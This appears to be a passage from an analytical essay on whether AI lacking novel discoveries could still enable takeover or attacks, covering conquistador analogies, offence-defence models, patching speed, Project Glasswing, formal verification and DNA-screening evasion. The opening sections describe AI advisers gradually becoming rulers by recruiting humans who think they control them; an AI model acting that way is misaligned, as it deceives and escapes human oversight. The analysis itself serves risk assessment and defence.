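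A few successes are enough to refute the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. To estimate how likely success is, we would also need to know how many similar expeditions set out. Three successes would be a 30% success rate if there were ten expeditions, but only 3% if there were a hundred.

A low success rate wouldn't be very reassuring if there were many attempts. With a 5% chance of success each time, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Spain could keep trying because a failed expedition did no harm to Spain, and the Incas apparently never heard what had happened to the Aztecs. But people would probably hear about a failed AI takeover and prepare for the next attempt.

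### What would apply to AI

The lesson that applies best to AI is that a weak group can become strong by recruiting people. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side. The advisers could do this without a new weapon, but they would need people who thought they were using the AI for their own purposes, as the Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés.

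His point about disunity is less convincing. He infers that competing AI systems could win despite fighting each other, since the conquistadors did. But Cortés could absorb the soldiers sent to arrest him because they spoke his language, shared his religion and wanted the same gold. Whether AI systems from rival companies would have that much in common is unknown.

The conquerors also kept the advantage of unfamiliarity for a surprisingly long time, whereas an AI that used known methods would probably surprise us mainly by its speed and scale. Speed and scale could still matter a great deal. The French army of 1940 was familiar with tanks, and lost largely because it couldn't react in time.

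Kokotajlo's own explanation is a problem for his conclusion. If the conquerors won mainly because of their experience of earlier conquests, then no AI has that advantage. He suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this lack, but the three campaigns can't support this, because nobody thinks Cortés was more intelligent than the people he defeated.

These cases therefore suggest that originality matters less and strategic judgement matters more. That partly supports the sceptic, because current models often lack judgement about a whole project. But it doesn't support the idea that a system must be capable of discovery before it can have such judgement. Pizarro judged very accurately what he could get away with, though he probably couldn't read and made no contribution to science.

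## Whether defenders gain when attackers have only known methods

Unlike the Aztecs, people facing an AI that used only existing methods could prepare for those methods years ahead. Old methods can do great damage, as WannaCry and sarin did, but one can still expect defenders to win most of the time against an attacker who never has anything new.

This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given investment or technology helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for several things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. AI could make attacks more common but less harmful, so a single verdict on the balance wouldn't mean much.

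### The argument at its strongest

If AI adds no new methods, every attack will be of a kind somebody has already described. Defenders can read the description, try the attack on their own systems and remove the weakness before anyone exploits it. They have far more money than criminals and terrorists. The research firm Gartner put global information security spending at over $200 billion in 2025. Defenders can also work openly. A bank can hire specialists, read its own source code, record what happens on its network and call the police, while a gang has to stay hidden and guess most of what the bank knows about its own systems. And defenders can have better models, because AI companies choose who gets their strongest systems first.

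Once everyone has fixed a flaw, attackers can never use it again. If they can't find new flaws, their methods should become less useful every year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is confident in ordinary good practice, which gives this view some support.

The argument holds only if defenders know the same methods as attackers, can afford to apply the remedy everywhere, and act as fast as attackers do. A lack of new discoveries helps only with the first condition. AI can make attacks cheaper and faster without discovering new methods.

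Even knowledge of existing methods is unevenly shared. America's National Security Agency knew about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years before it warned Microsoft, and a small water company doesn't know what the best specialists know. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that an attacker who invests something has an advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Defenders' combined wealth doesn't help a dentist whose computers nobody maintains.

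### A faster attack on an old flaw

Suppose a software company publishes a patch, and organisations install it at a steady rate, fixing half of the remaining exposed systems every 30 days. An attacker who needs 30 days to build a working attack will find 50% of the systems open, while one whose AI builds the same attack in one day will find 98% open. The second attacker has almost twice as many targets without any new discovery. If defenders also speed up and fix half of the remaining systems each day, only 50% will be open to the one-day attack.

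If it takes h days to fix half of the systems, the share still open on day t is 0.5^(t/h). The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Time to fix half of the exposed systems | Open on day 1 | Open on day 7 | Open on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99% | 95% | 79% |
| 30 days | 98% | 85% | 50% |
| 7 days | 91% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 day | 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so the balance wouldn't change if AI made both sides ten times as fast. But AI may speed up attackers more. Working out an attack from a patch is a programming task with a clear result, and a freely downloadable model has already done it for Firefox. Installing a patch on a hospital scanner means finding an hour when no patient needs it and checking that the scanner still works afterwards. The credit-rating agency Moody's found in October 2026 that organisations typically take three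 months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting. If "typically" means that half of those flaws are still open after three months, the top row of the table is the realistic one.

The formula overstates how well defenders do because some devices never receive a patch. If owners have abandoned 5% of a million systems, 50,000 targets remain however quickly the others are patched. But the formula also leaves out a defensive advantage, since defenders can often block an attack without the patch by switching off a feature or disconnecting a machine.

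### When both sides do more of the same

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes three ways technology can shift the balance between attackers and defenders. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did. It can change how an old form works, as machine guns and barbed wire did in the First World War. Or it can increase how much both sides put into a conflict. An AI that discovered nothing new would shift the balance mostly in the third way, which earlier researchers had largely neglected.

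Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that growth on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later. Their model of zero-days shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D and fixes them. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. If both search a lot, the defender finds almost all of the flaws, and the attacker has hardly any left to use.

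The model assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes only a share f of them, the attacker expects A × (1 − fD/N) instead, which changes the result a great deal. The table shows both cases when the two sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Attacker's usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Attacker's usable flaws if defenders fix a quarter |
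|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

If both sides search with equal effort, the attacker's total stops rising once each has found N/(2f) flaws. When f is below one half, that is more flaws than the program has, so more searching always helps the attacker. The search therefore reaches the later stage that favours defenders only if repairs keep up with it.

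Two of the model's other assumptions matter for AI. It assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers and their AI tools write new code every day. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both use similar AI models.

The same pattern appears in their model of an invasion. A border has ten places to attack, each with room for one division, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has two divisions, the defender has to spread them out, with a fifth of a division at each place. The attacker sends a whole division to each of two places, loses two fifths of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through in total. If each side has five divisions, the defender has half a division at each place and nothing gets through. The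 ratio of forces and the weapons are the same in both cases, but the larger defence is strong enough to stop an attack at every place.

Missile defence may never reach that stage. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100, so the damage keeps growing as both sides buy more. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path. They think swarms of defensive drones might manage it, but are far from certain.

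These models are deliberately simple and don't include pathogens. They are useful mainly for identifying what defenders need, which is enough resources to cover every weak point and a remedy that works at each one.

### Knowledge without a remedy

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps attackers and when it helps defenders. Whether a remedy exists is central to its analysis. For attackers, it matters whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. Defenders also need people to work on a solution, a solution that is possible, and a way to spread it at a reasonable cost.

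| What becomes known | Remedy | Spreading the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Easy where programs update themselves |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Locks without a master key | Somebody has to change them building by building |
| How to make a dangerous virus | A vaccine, for some viruses | Millions of people have to take it |
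| How to imitate a person's voice with AI | Not relying on voices to identify people | Everyone has to change a useful habit |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | Nothing adequate | Not applicable |

Uranium enrichment is the clearest counterexample to the optimistic argument that defenders gain when attackers have only known methods. Centrifuge enrichment has been familiar since the middle of the last century, but knowing how a centrifuge works doesn't help defenders build better shelters, and it hasn't made cities any safer from nuclear weapons.

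Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a publication but not skilled enough to have found the result themselves. They were writing about scientific papers, but a model that only explains and adapts old knowledge also brings more people into the zone. It can also help unskilled defenders use that knowledge, but they gain much less from it if the only remedy is to replace all the locks.

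### Thousands of flaws and few repairs

Software should be the easiest case for defenders, since patches usually work and often install automatically. Project Glasswing has tested this optimistic argument on a large scale. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it (Anthropic, 2026).

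Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which are often run by volunteers. Outside specialists, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious in these projects. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. By the time of the update, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of these (14%), and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

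By November the gap was much wider. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public records, with just 15 of the fixes since September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Most of the 37,966 are guesses that nobody has checked, so comparing the fixes with that total is misleading. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the records contain 4,866 flaws that maintainers know about but haven't fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Based on those flaws and the 217 fixes, maintainers had fixed about 4% of what Anthropic had reported to them.

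Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Each false report takes time away from real flaws. Anthropic has the same problem. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws by hand.

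In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the May update, security expert Bruce Schneier suspected that something was "fishy" about the data. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic withholds them partly because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but withholding them makes its claims hard to check.

A share of 4%, or even 14%, is far below the one half at which more searching starts to favour defenders in the extended model. But the public records cover only open-source software and leave out the partners' repairs to their own products, so the real share across all software must be higher. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the 217. Attackers also show little sign of having benefited so far. VulnCheck links 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that anyone has exploited. Defenders would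 be in danger if attackers with similar models found the same flaws before they were fixed, and Anthropic warned in May that such models would soon be widely available.

A comparison in the May update suggests that the bottleneck is fixing flaws rather than finding them. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a new Anthropic tool. This was more than were patched using Mythos Preview, because the companies were repairing their own code, while the flaws Mythos Preview found had to wait for volunteers to fix them. Anthropic has since said that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

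### Removing a whole class of flaws

Defenders don't have to find every flaw before attackers do if they can show that a program has none of a certain kind. Programmers normally test software by running it on many inputs, which doesn't show what it would do with the others. In formal verification, they instead write a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input, and another program checks the proof line by line. This used to be too much work for nearly everyone. The proof and development of seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years.

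In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that Claude found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

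The proofs cover 239 existing test programs built from the libraries. They show that each program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

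Proving that software is free of a certain kind of error is a better remedy than a patch because it works against flaws that nobody has found yet. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their main products to memory errors. If a proof rules out these errors, an attacker who knows only the familiar ways to exploit them gains nothing by working faster.

But the guarantee has limits. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of chip that few servers and hardly any personal computers use. Most use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the security firm Zellic has published what it believes is the first such proof for a complete x86 program under Linux. A library that is safe in a test program can also be unsafe in a larger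 program that uses it differently.

Somebody also has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the difficult part becomes writing down correctly what the software should do. They work for a company that sells this service, but the point is sound. A payment program can be free of memory errors and still send money to the wrong person. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel much safer on hearing that a system is "verified", because people use the word to mean so many different things.

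An easier way to remove opportunities for attackers is to delete code or switch off features that outsiders can reach but few people need. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls this the one thing that "reliably works", according to an article about a search through 25 open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Neither deletion nor proof will stop someone who logs in with a stolen password.

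### Vaccines, stockpiles and DNA orders

Defenders have a great advantage against known biological threats because they can store the remedy. The United States says it has enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, and there would be time to use it because vaccination can still protect people within a few days of exposure. A stock of antibiotics serves a similar purpose against anthrax. Antidotes to nerve agents also exist, but they have to reach victims within minutes, so a stockpile in another city would not help.

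Knowing about a disease doesn't guarantee a remedy. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and still have no vaccine against it. And even an excellent remedy may not reach everyone. Measles has had a vaccine since 1963, but it still kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly young children. These deaths result from the difficulty of vaccinating every child, without any attacker or new method.

New diseases are a harder case because the work can't start until people have identified the disease. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design within days. But no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until 2 December, when Britain did. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of those eleven months, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little time on its own.

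Speed matters here, as it does with patches. An outbreak that begins with 100 cases and doubles every week reaches about 14,000 cases after 50 days and 2 million after 100, though real outbreaks slow as people change their behaviour. An international programme aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Halving that time would prevent far more than half of the cases.

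In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects AI to help defenders understand new viruses and to develop and produce vaccines faster, while attackers still face the physical work. But defenders need a laboratory too, and only they need a product that is safe for billions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Better models may not offset that advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find cures for toxic agents made with a weaker one.

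Defenders can also try to prevent an attack by screening DNA orders, and many companies that make DNA compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported a test of this screening in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern so that the sequence changed but the protein might still work. The screening software missed many of the redesigned versions.

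Wittmann and colleagues told the software's makers before they told the public, and helped them repair it. The updated tools caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The team worked only on computers, so the results don't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

On the four-step scale of novelty, the redesigned proteins are an adaptation, but they were new enough to get past software that looked for close matches to known sequences. So an attacker may not need a new principle to evade a defence built on a list of known threats. The repair worked well because a solution existed and only a few organisations had to install it, which are the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe would give.

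The remaining weakness is that some companies don't screen DNA orders. Suppose these companies receive a fifth of orders and the rest go to companies that use the updated software. If the software catches 97% of dangerous orders, one placed at random has a 22% chance of getting through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03), and nearly all of that risk comes from the companies that don't screen. Making the software perfect would reduce the figure only to 20%. An attacker would also look for a company that doesn't screen, so a law requiring every company to screen would achieve more than a better algorithm.

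### The choices that could enable an attack

If attackers have only known methods, the outcome depends heavily on what other people do with the time they have. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues imagine that terrorists have already used AI in a large cyber, biological or chemical attack, and work backwards to the causes. They look for these in specific mistakes by others, namely AI developers, the distributors who pass models on, and governments.

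In a pre-mortem, Casper and colleagues describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine predictions that events could prove wrong. This method can't show how likely an attack is, because it begins by assuming one. But testable predictions are more useful than a general warning, and the paper's focus on human choices fits the evidence from Glasswing. Anthropic gave its model to defenders first, which gained them some months, but those months were useful only if someone had the time and the duty to repair the code.

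AI companies also have to choose which dangers to prepare for. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument in September that they should treat conventional terrorism about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bombs and guns are the most familiar methods, and societies have had over a century to study them, yet they still kill people every year.

### Whether surprise needs a new method

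A novel method can favour attackers because nobody has prepared for it, which gives some support to the discovery requirement. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine gas on a large scale for the first time, and the soldiers opposite them fled or died along several kilometres of the front. But the German commanders hadn't expected such success and had too few reserves to exploit it. Within days the Allies were handing out simple cloth masks, and better ones followed. Gas caused only around 1% of the war's military deaths.

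The chlorine wasn't a discovery either. Chemists had known about it since the eighteenth century, and only its use as a weapon on that scale was a surprise. On 11 September 2001, attackers who had taken flying lessons used knives to hijack airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Their method relied on people expecting hijackers to land and negotiate. It began to fail little more than an hour after the first crash, when passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought back.

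Attackers can surprise defenders with an expected method by using it in an unexpected place. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the German army knew that the Allies were preparing to invade from the sea but not where, and Allied deception made it spread its troops along the coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the landings to illustrate their invasion model, in which the attacker's surprise comes entirely from the choice of place. An AI that could search a million computers for the one that nobody had patched would have the same kind of advantage.

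Most terrorists seem to prefer familiar methods. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, argues that they have historically chosen cheap, reliable and adaptable technology over sophisticated innovations.

Novelty helps attackers most when it defeats a remedy that defenders have already paid for and can't quickly replace. A new strain that escaped the smallpox vaccine would make a large stockpile useless. A new software attack is usually less serious, because defenders can write another patch.

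It also matters whether defenders hear about the discovery. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break most of the encryption then protecting the internet. No such computer existed, so cryptographers had time to develop replacements, and the American standards agency approved the first of them in 2024. If a government had found the method in secret and built the machine first, it could have broken that encryption before anyone else knew to replace it.

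Defenders gain more from discovery than attackers do when defenders lack a remedy, or when their remedy is too expensive to use everywhere. A vaccine against HIV, or against every strain of influenza, would help defenders far more than another fact about the virus would help an attacker. If AI couldn't make discoveries, defenders would have to manage without such vaccines, while attackers could keep using the many old methods that still have no remedy.
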